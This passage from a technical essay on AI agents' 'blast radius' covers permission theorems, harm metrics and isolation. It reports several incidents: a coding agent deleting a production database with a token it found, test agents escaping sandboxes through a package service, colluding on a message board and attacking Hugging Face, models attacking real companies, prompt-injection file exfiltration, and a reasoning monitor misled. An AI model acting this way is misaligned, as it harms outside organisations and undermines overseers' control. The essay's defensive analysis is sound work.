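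The shop must value what the reachable effects could do together, because adding up separate values for each capability would miss the harm that comes from the pair. Letting the agent email only the customer who wrote in would not help much, since that customer may be the attacker. OpenAI's guide discusses a similar agent, which summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Having a person approve each message limits what the agent can send, but the agent has still read the sensitive records and might disclose them through another permitted path.

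### A ceiling that shrinks along a chain

Agents often pass work to other agents, and each hand-off gives an attacker another component to take over. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a scheme that limits the harm at every step of such a chain. A person starts a task, and a first agent passes parts of it to sub-agents. Software outside the models keeps a signed record of what each participant p may do. The record includes a set of permitted resources R(p), a ceiling β_max(p) and the running total β_used(p) already spent. Each resource r has a rating blast(r) between 0 and 1, fixed when the system goes live. The maximal blast radius is

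BR(p) = R(p) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(p) − β_used(p)}.

These are the resources that p has permission to use and whose ratings fit within the remaining allowance.

A participant p with a ceiling of 0.7 that has used 0.2 has 0.5 left, so it can't use a resource rated 0.6. Two resources rated 0.3 are both in the set because each fits within 0.5, but using one leaves only 0.2, which is not enough for the other. The set therefore lists every resource p could use next, even if p couldn't use them all. This overstates the damage p could do, which is safer than understating it. The ceiling separately keeps the total rating of the resources p uses from exceeding 0.7.

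The monotonicity theorem states that for each participant pᵢ in the chain,

BR(pᵢ) ⊆ BR(pᵢ₋₁).

A sub-agent can never have a larger blast radius than its parent, the agent that gave it work. The software computes a sub-agent's permitted resources by intersecting its parent's with those its own role needs, so R cannot grow. The ceiling never rises along the chain, and a sub-agent starts with at least its parent's spending on its account, so its remaining allowance cannot exceed its parent's. Any rating that fits within the sub-agent's allowance therefore also fits within its parent's. Since both sets in the definition are subsets of the parent's, their intersection, the blast radius, is a subset of the parent's blast radius. The same argument applies at every later hand-off.

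The theorem doesn't require the radius to shrink. If every ceiling stays at 0.7 and the permitted resources don't change, the bound stays the same. Muruaga's suggested default multiplies the ceiling by 0.7 at each hand-off. In the example, a sub-agent would then have a ceiling of 0.49 with 0.2 already used. The remaining 0.29 is too little to reach either of the resources rated 0.3.

The accounting has to stay correct throughout the session. If an agent with 0.5 left starts two sub-agents and each keeps its own copy of the running total, each might spend up to 0.5. Together they could exceed the ceiling even though every chain satisfies the theorem. Having both draw on one shared total prevents this.

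The ratings also involve judgement. Muruaga computes them as 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity, and gives illustrative scores of 0.72 for a customer's personal record and 0.78 for sending an external email. A support agent that reads one record and sends one reply would use 1.50, and a ceiling of 0.7 would block either action on its own. The shop would have to set its own ratings and ceiling, and the theorem does not show whether they are sensible.

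The more serious limit is that R(p) contains only declared resources. If a tool can reach a database that nobody listed, that database is in no participant's R(p), and an attacker can use it without contradicting the theorem. Muruaga has not machine-checked the proof, but it is short enough to follow by hand, and a missing resource is the greater worry for the shop.

### Forbidding combinations

Ratings cannot express the danger of reading records and sending email in the same session. Muruaga handles this with a list X of forbidden pairs of action types. The software remembers which types an agent has used and refuses any action that would complete a pair. The Composition Soundness theorem assumes that each outcome the shop wants to prevent requires both actions in at least one pair in X, and that the software checks actions one at a time. Under those assumptions, no sequence of allowed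 actions can produce a forbidden outcome, because the software would refuse the action that completed the required pair.

The result depends on X being complete. On InjecAgent, a public set of test cases with malicious instructions planted in tool results, the full list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% succeeded when one pair was removed.

The shop has a further problem because its agent must both read orders and email customers. Muruaga allows the task description, which the agent cannot change, to lift the ban on a pair of actions when the task explicitly requires both. Here that would lift the ban that protects the 50,000 records. The theorem would still cover every other pair, but the shop would need a finer rule for this one, such as letting the agent read only the records of the customer it is answering.

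### What the 3,154 cases measured

Muruaga tested the scheme on 3,154 cases in six test sets. Two of the sets come from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which agents carry out tasks while attackers plant instructions. In the main method, the test program inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, and Muruaga checked whether the surrounding software allowed the attacker's call. This method suits the study of blast radius because it assumes the model has already failed.

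| Test set | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation chains of 2 to 8 steps | 99 | All gave the expected outcome |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | Data theft fell from 100% to 0%; direct harm fell from 100% to 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 400 | 15% of attacks succeeded, against 100% without the checks |
| AgentDojo, cost to ordinary work | 949 | Agents completed 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points fewer tasks |
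| AgentDojo, attack call inserted | 609 | Data theft fell to 0%, destruction from 38.6% to 4.0%, manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1% |
| Attacks that Muruaga designed | 43 | All matched the model's predictions |

The agent's score on ordinary tasks fell 13.9 points when the software refused every action that needed approval and 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions. With approvals available, the agent lost 13 points on tasks in the messaging service Slack and none on travel bookings.

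The 60.4% for direct harm matters most to the shop. Those attacks needed a single action that the agent had permission to take, with harmful details filled in. A refund on the wrong customer's order is this kind of attack, and Muruaga says that such attacks need a check on the details of each request. The self-designed attacks revealed another gap. The software doesn't track an agent's actions across sessions, so an attacker can read data in one session and send it in the next. The model predicted that this attack would succeed, and it did.

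The results support the ban on combinations better than they support the measure of blast radius. The 99 delegation chains are the main test of the monotonicity theorem, and some of the attacks that Muruaga designed also check it. Both sets of tests show that the program follows the rules, which is useful, but they give little evidence of how much harm a deployed agent could do. All the benchmarks are synthetic, and an attacker who adapted over many turns might do better than one who inserted a single call.

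### Grading the harm that happened

Security tests usually report the share of attacks that succeed. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) instead grades each test run by the worst action the agent completed, based on whether anyone can undo it, whether it affects people other than the user, and whether it gives someone new privileges. L0 means no harm, and L1 means a control blocked an attempt. L2 covers reversible effects on the user alone, and L3 covers irreversible ones. L4 covers effects on others, L5 covers new privileges, and L6 covers a chain of increasingly serious actions.

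In one experiment, the researcher removed dangerous tools, including the one for sending email, from an agent built on GPT-4o mini. The attack success rate, the usual measure, fell from 40% to 0%. But the severity scale showed that the agent had still reached the attacker in one run by adding the attacker's address to a calendar event containing the message. Removing a tool may leave the capability in place, and a graph with an arrow from the calendar to outside addresses would have shown this before any test. A second defence, which marked untrusted text so the model could recognise it, lowered the success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs at L5 or L6 rose from one to three. With so few severe runs, the increase could be chance.

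The scale grades what happened in a test, whereas blast radius concerns what could happen. The scale also doesn't measure quantity. The shop's agent would be graded L4 whether it sent a stranger one customer's record or all 50,000. The shop could still use the levels to sort the effects its agent could have, then count money and records within each level.

### Measuring distance

Parisel uses "blast radius" for something quite different, the distance between two actions in a company's structure. Resources form a tree, with the whole organisation at the root and departments and teams below it. For actions on different resources,

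d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D+1),

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources and F, between 1 and 2, reflects their sensitivity. In Parisel's example, two resources with F = 1.75 are 0.875 apart if one belongs to Operations and the other to Corporate, the two main branches. The distance falls to about 0.219 between Finance and Engineering, which are both within Operations, and to about 0.014 between two resources in the same Finance team.

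A designer can use this to find an agent whose permissions connect parts of a company that ought to stay apart. Parisel states that it doesn't measure damage. Reading a database and deleting it are at distance zero because both involve the same resource. The shop's order records and refund account would probably belong to the same department, so they would be close together however much money an attacker could move.

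Distance also affects Parisel's calculation of reach, because the influence graph connects two agents only if the distance their permissions span meets a threshold the company chooses. In the worked example the threshold is 0.21875, so the graph omits a real connection with a value of about 0.014. A graph that leaves out real connections cannot give a safe upper bound in Miller's sense, so anyone computing effective reach this way should set the threshold to zero.

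### Expected harm

Sriram Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, adapt a formula that banks use for loan losses. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, write

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius.

Blast radius here means exposure, such as the number of records or the amount of money an action can reach. Severity falls if the organisation can detect and reverse the harm. If the shop notices half of all wrongful refunds in time and recovers 40% of those, it gets back 20% of the money and loses the rest. It cannot undo the leak of a record.

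They compute the probability from a constant chance h of a harmful action at each step, over T steps:

1 − (1 − h)^T.

With h = 0.001, the probability of harm is 39% after 500 steps and 63% after 1,000. If q is the chance of getting through T steps without harm, the chance of harm over 2T steps is 1 − q² = (1 − q)(1 + q), which is always less than 2(1 − q). Each additional step adds risk, but less than the one before, because some runs have already gone wrong. Nagaraj and Lee remark that when h is small, doubling the number of steps raises the probability more than proportionally, which contradicts their own formula.

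Multiplying the three averages can also badly underestimate the expected loss, because an attack may raise the probability of harm, make it harder to detect and widen what the agent can reach, all at once. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, which uses illustrative numbers, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages. The error can be much larger. Suppose the shop faces an attack on 3% of days, when the model has a 50% chance of failing and €200,000 is exposed. On other days the chance is 0.1% and only €100 is exposed. The average probability is about 1.6% and the average exposure about €6,100, so their product is roughly €97 a day. The true average loss is €3,000 a day, almost all of it from attack days.

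Nagaraj and Lee therefore argue for measuring exposure under attack, when an agent may use permissions it normally never uses. By that measure, the shop's refund engine has an exposure of €200,000, even if it pays out only a few hundred euros on an ordinary day.

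## How part of the blast radius goes unseen

The €200,000 estimate assumes that the payment token can only issue refunds, as the supplier says, but nobody at the shop has checked this. Suppose an engineer looks up the token's permissions in the payment provider's settings and finds that it also allows payouts to any bank account. The engineer then finds that the shop keeps the token in a settings file that the harness reads when it starts. The shop's account with the provider holds €1,500,000.

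Each discovery would matter less without the other. If only the refund engine could use the token, the model still couldn't cause anything except refunds, because the engine has no function for payouts. If the harness held a token limited to refunds, an attacker could get round the €100 cap, but the money would go back to customers who had paid it. Together, the two problems create a path in the graph from the model through the harness to the whole balance. The harness has passed tests on sample requests, but nobody has shown that the model can't get it to use the token in some other way, so a safe estimate has to include that path. The amount within reach is therefore €1,500,000, as it already was when the shop wrote down €200,000.

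### Effective reach minus declared reach

Let R_e be a component's effective reach and R_d its declared reach. The effects missing from the documents are

R_e \ R_d,

meaning everything in the first set that is not in the second. To turn this into harm, let h(S) be the worst that the effects in a set S could do together. The invisible blast radius is then

h(R_e) − h(R_e ∩ R_d).

For the shop's money, the invisible part is €1,500,000 − €200,000 = €1,300,000. The formula subtracts one total from another because some effects, such as reading records and sending email, do more harm together than apart. If a system's documents mention reading customer records but not sending files to outside addresses, the whole leak counts as invisible. This is right because nobody who relied on the documents could have foreseen it.

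Documents can also list effects that a component cannot cause. This error wastes some attention but does not hide any harm.

The phrase "invisible blast radius" has no standard definition in computer security, and writers use related terms loosely. Anthropic's engineering account *How we contain Claude across products* uses "theoretical blast radius" for the damage a failure could do, whether or not anyone has documented it.

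### Why checks on the verified side miss it

Suppose two shops run identical software, but one has a refund-only token that the harness cannot read and the other has the token described above. The proof about the refund engine is valid in both shops, every test of the engine gives the same result because the engine never requests a payout, and an auditor who reads the email connector finds the same code. None of these checks can reveal which shop has the larger blast radius, because the difference lies in a setting at the payment provider and the location of a file, neither of which is part of a verified component.

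Everyday use doesn't reveal excess permissions either, because they don't cause errors. Teams can leave them in place for years, whereas a token with too few permissions fails on the first refund and somebody fixes it that afternoon.

The shop could find the token's excess permissions by testing the token directly, for example by attempting a €1 payout to a second account it owns. But this tests the credential rather than the engine, and an engineer would have to either suspect that payouts were possible or try every operation the provider offers.

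The cases below come mostly from companies' accounts of their own failures, and one comes from an angry customer. They are good evidence that each mechanism occurs but poor evidence of how often, because companies can't report failures they never noticed.

### A credential that allows more than its purpose

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. When it encountered a credential that didn't match, it decided, without asking, to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. To do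 this, it looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also authorised the deletion of volumes, including the one with the live data. A single request deleted that volume, in nine seconds by Crane's account, although the agent's task involved only a trial copy. Nothing in a token records why somebody created it, so only people know its intended use, while the provider accepts any request the token authorises.

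The backups disappeared too. Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* classes this as a failure of separation, because the primary data and the recovery data were in the same domain, which the agent could reach. Crane restored the service from a three-month-old copy and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, a member of Railway's staff, disputes Crane's claim that Railway's tokens had no scopes and so each could do everything. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace or one project, and that this one had access to the whole account because the process of creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Both accounts can be largely correct. As Abdelwahab describes them, the narrower tokens restrict where they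 work but not which operations they permit, so a project token made for domain changes might still have been able to delete that project's storage. Only a fourth method, meant for outside applications, offered finer permissions.

Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane says that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab says that the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable, but that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere for disasters. Railway eventually recovered the data, so the permanent loss was smaller than Crane feared. But for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, while the rental firms had customers at the counter.

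Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the API, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. Anyone who knew only the dashboard would have believed that deletions were reversible. On 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for the API.

PocketOS had also told the agent in its project rules not to run destructive commands unless asked, but the rule did not limit what the token could do.

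### An approved destination with other functions

An allowlist specifies the network destinations a sandbox may contact. It seems to define exactly what the sandbox can reach, and Anthropic treated it that way in Claude Cowork, a product that works on files on the user's computer. The list had to include Anthropic's own service because the product cannot run without it.

An outside researcher reported that if an attacker got a malicious file into the user's folder, instructions hidden in it could lead the model to upload the user's other files to an account the attacker controlled on Anthropic's service. The network check let the upload through because Anthropic's service was on its list of allowed destinations, so the files got out even though every part of the sandbox worked as intended.

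Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as "a capability grant" than as a filter. If L is the list and F(d) is the set of functions available at destination d, the declared reach looks like "may contact the members of L", while the effective reach is

⋃ F(d), taken over every d in L,

and each of those functions may work on any account at that destination, not just the user's. The set can also grow without any change to the list, because the company that runs the destination can add a function on any day it likes.

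The shop's list contains only the email provider and the payment provider. Suppose the email provider lets anyone with the account's credential set up automatic forwarding. A designer who approved the provider "for sending replies" has then also approved, without writing it down, a way to copy all of the shop's incoming mail to a stranger.

Anthropic's fix was a check inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that session's own credential. Anthropic also reports that the long-established parts of its sandboxes held up, while the component it had written itself, the program that applied the allowlist, failed. Similarly, the bugs in the verified systems of 2017 were in custom connecting code.

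### Input that arrives before the boundary

Some boundaries take effect only after a program has started running. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks users who open a folder whether they trust its contents. According to its documentation, nothing in the folder could act until the user agreed. But the program read the folder's settings file at startup, before asking, and that file could contain a hook, which is a command the program runs automatically at a set point. When a developer opened someone else's code to review it, the program could therefore run that person's command before the developer saw the question.

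Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws of this kind. In each, the program processed material from an untrusted folder before the user could refuse. Anthropic fixed all three by waiting until the user accepts before reading or running such settings.

These flaws are hard to find by examining the boundary, because the boundary itself worked. A test that opens a folder, clicks "no" and confirms that nothing happens afterwards would pass, so the tester also has to check what the program did before the question appeared. At the shop, the equivalent would be an email connector that opens attachments to build a preview before any check on the message has run. The harm wouldn't depend on the model, which wouldn't have seen the email yet.

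### A package service that led to the internet

What an agent can reach from inside a sandbox depends on what surrounds the sandbox, and designers often describe those surroundings from memory or from a plan. The largest known failure of this kind happened at OpenAI in July 2026, during tests of how well its models could attack computer systems.

The tests included ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must find and use a security flaw. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and placed the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. To let the agents install software packages, OpenAI ran an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which fetched packages from public sites and passed them on. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described this setup as "a highly isolated environment" in which the network could be used only to install packages.

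On a graph, the sandbox had no arrow to the internet and was connected to it only through the package service. Agents exploited flaws in that service to send their own requests through it to the internet. They then collected credentials that people had left exposed in public and used them, along with other flaws, to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for material about the tests they were trying to pass.

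The technical report that OpenAI published in August lists what the agents reached:

| Where | What the agents reached |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Ran their own code on 41 production servers, with full control of at least one; obtained production credentials and limited internal data; downloaded four private code repositories; gained administrator-level access to one connected cluster of servers |
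| OpenAI's research systems | Gained administrator control of a cluster; read 956 stored secrets |
| Other companies' services | Used accounts whose credentials were already public; took over one customer's application on the cloud service Modal |

OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written during its investigation, reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

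The package service's maker did not know about its flaws, but the order of events suggests this was more than bad luck. Agents had already taken over the service in late June. After it broke down on 4 July, OpenAI's responders removed a shared credential, blocked the vulnerable routes and rebuilt it. This removed the flaws they knew about but left the service's path to the internet in place. On 8 July, a day after tests resumed, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service by another route.

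Miller's topology-based bound would have included that path from the start, without anyone having to know of a flaw. But the same bound puts the internet within reach of almost every sandbox that can install software, and a designer who sees that warning everywhere will soon ignore it. Counting only what the service is supposed to do would leave the path out. OpenAI believed that the service would only fetch packages, but no separate component enforced this.

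The package service also connected agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. Many sandboxes shared one credential for the service, and agents discovered that they could leave notes for one another there. METR and Redwood Research, outside groups that investigated at OpenAI's request, counted 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on this improvised message board, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack. An estimate of one sandbox's blast radius would have assumed an agent working alone, but these agents could soon use one another's discoveries.

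### A simulation connected to the real internet

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems, as it reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional company's network. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises.

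In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious package on the public site that distributes most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in the hour or so it was available. In the third, a model that couldn't reach its fictional target broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

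Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The first search had missed it because it overlooked a group of records. A second, much broader search covered 481 million records, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Searching past records for undeclared access therefore takes a lot of work, and a first attempt can miss some of it.

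OpenAI's agents had to find unknown flaws to get out, whereas in the Anthropic incidents the way out was already open. A connection attempt from inside the sandbox before the tests began would have revealed this in seconds. Nobody made one, apparently because the exercise had already been described as isolated. The model's instructions repeated that description, although the sandbox could still reach the internet. Anthropic lists checking every internet path in advance among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

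Anthropic has changed its mind about why the models behaved as they did. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had treated real systems as part of the exercise because the instructions encouraged them to. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing in the simulation despite considerable evidence against it, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers replayed the malicious package run with clearer signs that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but its behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. These findings matter a great deal for judging the model but less for the blast radius, because the connection was open whatever the model believed. Anthropic thinks none of the incidents would have happened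 if the machines had been cut off from the internet as intended.

The false description also weakened the supervision. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. One of them, which reads the reasoning a model writes down as it works, would have missed the malicious package because Mythos 5's reasoning wrongly persuaded it that the environment was simulated and nothing real was at stake. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

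Not every such incident involves hidden reach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these cases from one at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, where Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet. The testers there had deliberately given the model internet access, so the harm fell in the visible part of the blast radius.

### Isolation that keeps the watchers out

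Companies often install endpoint detection software, which watches the programs running on their computers for signs of an intrusion. When Anthropic offered Claude Cowork to businesses, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor what happened inside it. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine with its own operating system. This isolation contains the agent, but it also makes the virtual machine look like one opaque program to the security software.

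Unlike the other causes, the virtual machine reduces the agent's effective reach, but it also removes one way to discover that the declared reach is wrong. If the shop ran its agent in such a machine and had overlooked a connection, its security software might not detect the agent using it. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

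Even with better access to the logs, investigators could miss data that an agent sends out through a permitted route, because the log records a successful, authorised request. If 50,000 customer records left through the shop's email connector, the messages carrying them would look like all the others in the log, unless it also kept their contents and somebody examined them.

Agents may be able to reach the tools that monitor them. The 956 secrets that OpenAI's agents read included credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that any agent used them to blind the tool, and an alert from that tool on 19 July started the full investigation. But a graph of an agent system should include its monitors as nodes, with arrows to them from anything that can switch them off.

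### Trust that rises in transit

Some designs use a second model to read untrusted text and pass a short summary to the main agent, which never sees the original. This helps if the main agent treats the summary as cautiously as it would the original text. Anthropic warns that the main agent may instead trust the summary more than it would trust a web page, because the summary comes from a sub-agent in the company's own system. An attacker who can influence the summary would then benefit from that extra trust.

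*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, divides this into two steps. In provenance loss, a system drops the information about where a statement came from. In safety attribute laundering, the statement then appears to have a stronger role than its origin warrants. Even if the wording is unchanged, a later component may be unable to tell a customer's assertion from the shop's policy, and checking the wording can't recover the missing source.

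The first step does not require an attacker. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) measured how often models lose the meaning of the label "unverified, requester-reported" when they condense claims of authorisation. Five summarisers lost it in 10% to 13% of cases. The paper also tested five models as memory compressors, which shorten an agent's history so that it can keep working. The best of these, Mistral-7B, lost the meaning in 36% of cases, and the worst, Llama-3.1-8B, in 90%. All five are small by current standards, and a stronger model might keep the label more often. Losing the label also changed the decisions of monitors that read the condensed text. Ordinary code can cause a similar loss. According to *Compaction Laundering* (2026), some open-source coding agents blur the distinction between the user's words and a tool's output when they compress a conversation, while others preserve it.

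OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that did not consistently distrust goals passed on by other agents. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, recognising that the task didn't call for harming an outside company. Another agent then posted a go-ahead on the message board, with a six-minute deadline.

Suppose the shop adds a model that summarises long complaints for the main agent. The design document gives this model no tools, so its declared reach is a paragraph of text. A customer writes that a manager has already approved a refund, the summary reads "refund approved by manager", and the main agent acts on it. The summariser's effective reach therefore includes whatever it can lead the main agent to do with refunds, customer records and email, and after the payment-token discovery possibly the whole balance. The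 graph is missing an arrow from the summariser to the main agent, which is easy to leave out because text doesn't look like a capability.

### When one engineer knew

If the engineer who installed the payment token had known all along that it allowed payouts but told nobody, would the extra €1,300,000 have been invisible?

Under the definition, the effect counts as invisible even though one colleague knew about it, because declared reach includes only what the design documents and policies list, and this effect wasn't listed. Declared reach is meant to inform decisions, and the people who approved the agent, set the €100 cap and chose how closely to watch it were all working from €200,000. The colleague's private knowledge didn't change any of those choices.

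The OpenAI incident is a real and more troubling case of this, because the people who knew hadn't chosen to keep silent. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board, and some reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to link suspicious network activity to a test run that was using the package service as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. At least two parts of the company therefore had this information when the service failed in early July, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. The tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some of these early signals could have led to an earlier response.

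The PocketOS case raises the opposite question of whether an effect can be declared and still unseen. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as saying that "wiping a volume deletes all backups." If a supplier's manual counts as a declaration, the loss of the backups was visible and PocketOS overlooked it. If only PocketOS's own documents count, it was invisible. The second reading is more useful for containment because it measures the gap between what the agent can do and what the people responsible for it have taken into account. On this reading, declared reach is always relative to someone. The account-wide token's ability to delete volumes was a serious surprise to Crane but not to Railway's engineers. Copying one line from the manual into a design document can therefore reduce the invisible blast radius without changing the effective one.

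One weakness of this definition is that the shop could reduce its invisible blast radius to zero by writing "the agent may be able to do anything" in its design document. That would declare every effect without making anyone safer or better informed. The definition works only if each entry is specific enough for someone to quantify the harm and decide whether to accept it. For the payment token, "payment operations" is too vague, but "payouts to any bank account, up to the full balance of €1,500,000" is specific enough.

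## Isolating the components that are not verified

The payment token is dangerous because the harness can read it, and the harness acts on text from an unverified model. Putting the token where the harness can't reach it would be safer than testing the harness more thoroughly. This is an example of isolation, which means running a component inside a boundary that other software or hardware enforces, so that the component can affect the outside only through channels the boundary allows.

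### The argument and the objections to it

The argument for isolating an unverified component has three premises:

1. The isolating layer is correct, so it blocks everything except the channels its settings allow.
2. Every path from the component to the outside passes through that layer.
3. The owner can afford to lose whatever is inside.

If all of this is true, a failure of the component can harm only what is inside the boundary, except through the allowed channels. This argument doesn't depend on the model being reliable, so the conclusion still holds after a successful prompt injection.

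An isolating layer is itself a program and may have flaws. A container, for example, gives a program its own view of the files and network, but the program still shares the host machine's kernel with everything else on the machine. One flaw in that kernel can let the program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, can be much smaller than a full operating system. Engineers can examine a small program closely, and they have proved a few correct, but even these proofs don't cover hardware faults.

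Designers also overlook paths, as OpenAI did with the route through its package service. It helps to start with a layer that allows nothing and then grant each channel by name. The list of grants is then a complete list of the direct paths, and a program can compare it with the design. The list still omits covert channels such as timing.

The premise about loss is the hardest to satisfy, because an agent with nothing valuable inside its boundary may not be able to do anything useful. For example, a support agent that can't see any orders can't answer customers' questions about them. The owner can keep backups elsewhere, reset the environment after each task and move credentials outside the boundary, but none of this undoes a leak. The owner still has to decide whether the remaining loss is acceptable to the business, because no proof about the layer can settle that.

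### A helicopter with hostile camera software

The clearest success for isolation comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2012 to 2017. One of its test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. DARPA hired professional attackers, the Red Team, who took over the original version in 2013. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that this took them less than an hour. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) reports that the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they chose.

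The helicopter has two main computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and moves the controls. The mission computer communicates with the ground station, manages the camera and passes navigation commands to the flight computer. The original mission software was a single program of about 87,000 lines running on Linux, with no internal barriers to stop an attacker who got into one part from reaching the rest.

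The HACMS team put seL4 beneath this software. seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating system core, with about 10,000 lines of C. A program running on it can use a region of memory or a message channel only if it holds an unforgeable ticket for it, which is a capability in Saltzer and Schroeder's older sense. Klein and colleagues describe computer-checked proofs of four properties:

- The C code does only what seL4's specification allows.
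- No component ever gains more authority than the access policy gives it.
- No component can change data that the policy doesn't let it change.
- No component can learn about another without permission, although the proof doesn't cover leaks through timing.

Boeing's engineers, who were not verification specialists, did most of the conversion. They first ran the whole mission program unchanged in a virtual machine on seL4. Klein and colleagues point out that this step adds no security, because an attacker who gets into the virtual machine can still reach everything worth protecting. The engineers then split up the program, putting the camera software and the data recorder in separate partitions, each with its own copy of Linux. Engineers rewrote the navigation software in Ivory, a language that prevents common memory errors, and also used Ivory to write a new component that authenticates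 commands from the ground.

A system of this size contains tens of thousands of tickets and other kernel objects, and one wrong entry could open an unintended path. The team therefore used CAmkES, a tool that generates the settings from a description of the components and their connections. It also generates a proof that the settings allow the same connections as the description. This proof is evidence for the premise about paths, which designers usually have to assume.

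### What the attackers were given

DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study, reports that a Red Team with the source code and all the documentation spent six weeks trying to break into the rebuilt helicopter and failed. The engineers then gave the team root access (full administrator control) inside the camera partition, to simulate an attack that had already succeeded against the Linux software. The attackers could not get out of the partition.

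In February 2017, the helicopter flew under attack with a safety pilot aboard. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the project's final report, describes two attacks. One used a malicious device in the data recorder's USB storage port to try to make the camera fold itself away, which would have ended the mission. The attack worked against the old software, but in the new version the virus from the device could not leave the data recorder's partition.

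For the other attack, Boeing altered the camera software to report a false position outside the permitted flying area. In one navigation mode, the helicopter circles whatever the camera is pointing at, so the camera itself guides the aircraft, as Cofer says in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (McKenna, 2017). A separate component, the geo-fence, compared the helicopter's position and velocity with the permitted area and made the helicopter hold its position before it crossed the edge.

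Isolation stopped the USB attack but not the false position, which travelled through a channel the camera partition was meant to use. The geo-fence limited the damage, but a hostile camera could still draw the helicopter to the wrong place inside the fence or send false pictures. Klein and colleagues accept that an attacker in the camera partition can send wrong data to the mission software, which checks what it receives. A check can reject impossible data but may accept a plausible false position. The later drone design in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) therefore combines seL4's isolation with monitors that watch the drone while it runs.

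In a demonstration on a small quadcopter, attackers entered through the camera software. On an unprotected version, they replaced the encryption keys and took control of the aircraft. On the protected version, they couldn't reach the keys, so they overloaded the camera's Linux partition until it crashed. The rest of the quadcopter kept working, and the operator restarted the partition within seconds. Losing the camera was acceptable because the quadcopter didn't need it to fly and the operator could restore it.

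### What nobody had proved

The evidence for the helicopter's isolation was strong, but it consisted of a partial proof and a demanding test by skilled attackers who started inside the system. DARPA therefore overstates the case when it writes that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck in that partition". The finished proofs of seL4 covered versions for ARM processors, whereas the helicopter's mission computer had an Intel Core i7. When Rockwell Collins published the final report, the proof for 64-bit Intel processors still had gaps in the step that connects the design to the C code. Even on ARM, the finished proof for the version that hosts virtual machines covered correct functioning but not the security properties.

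Other parts had no proof at all:

- **The flight computer** ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world.
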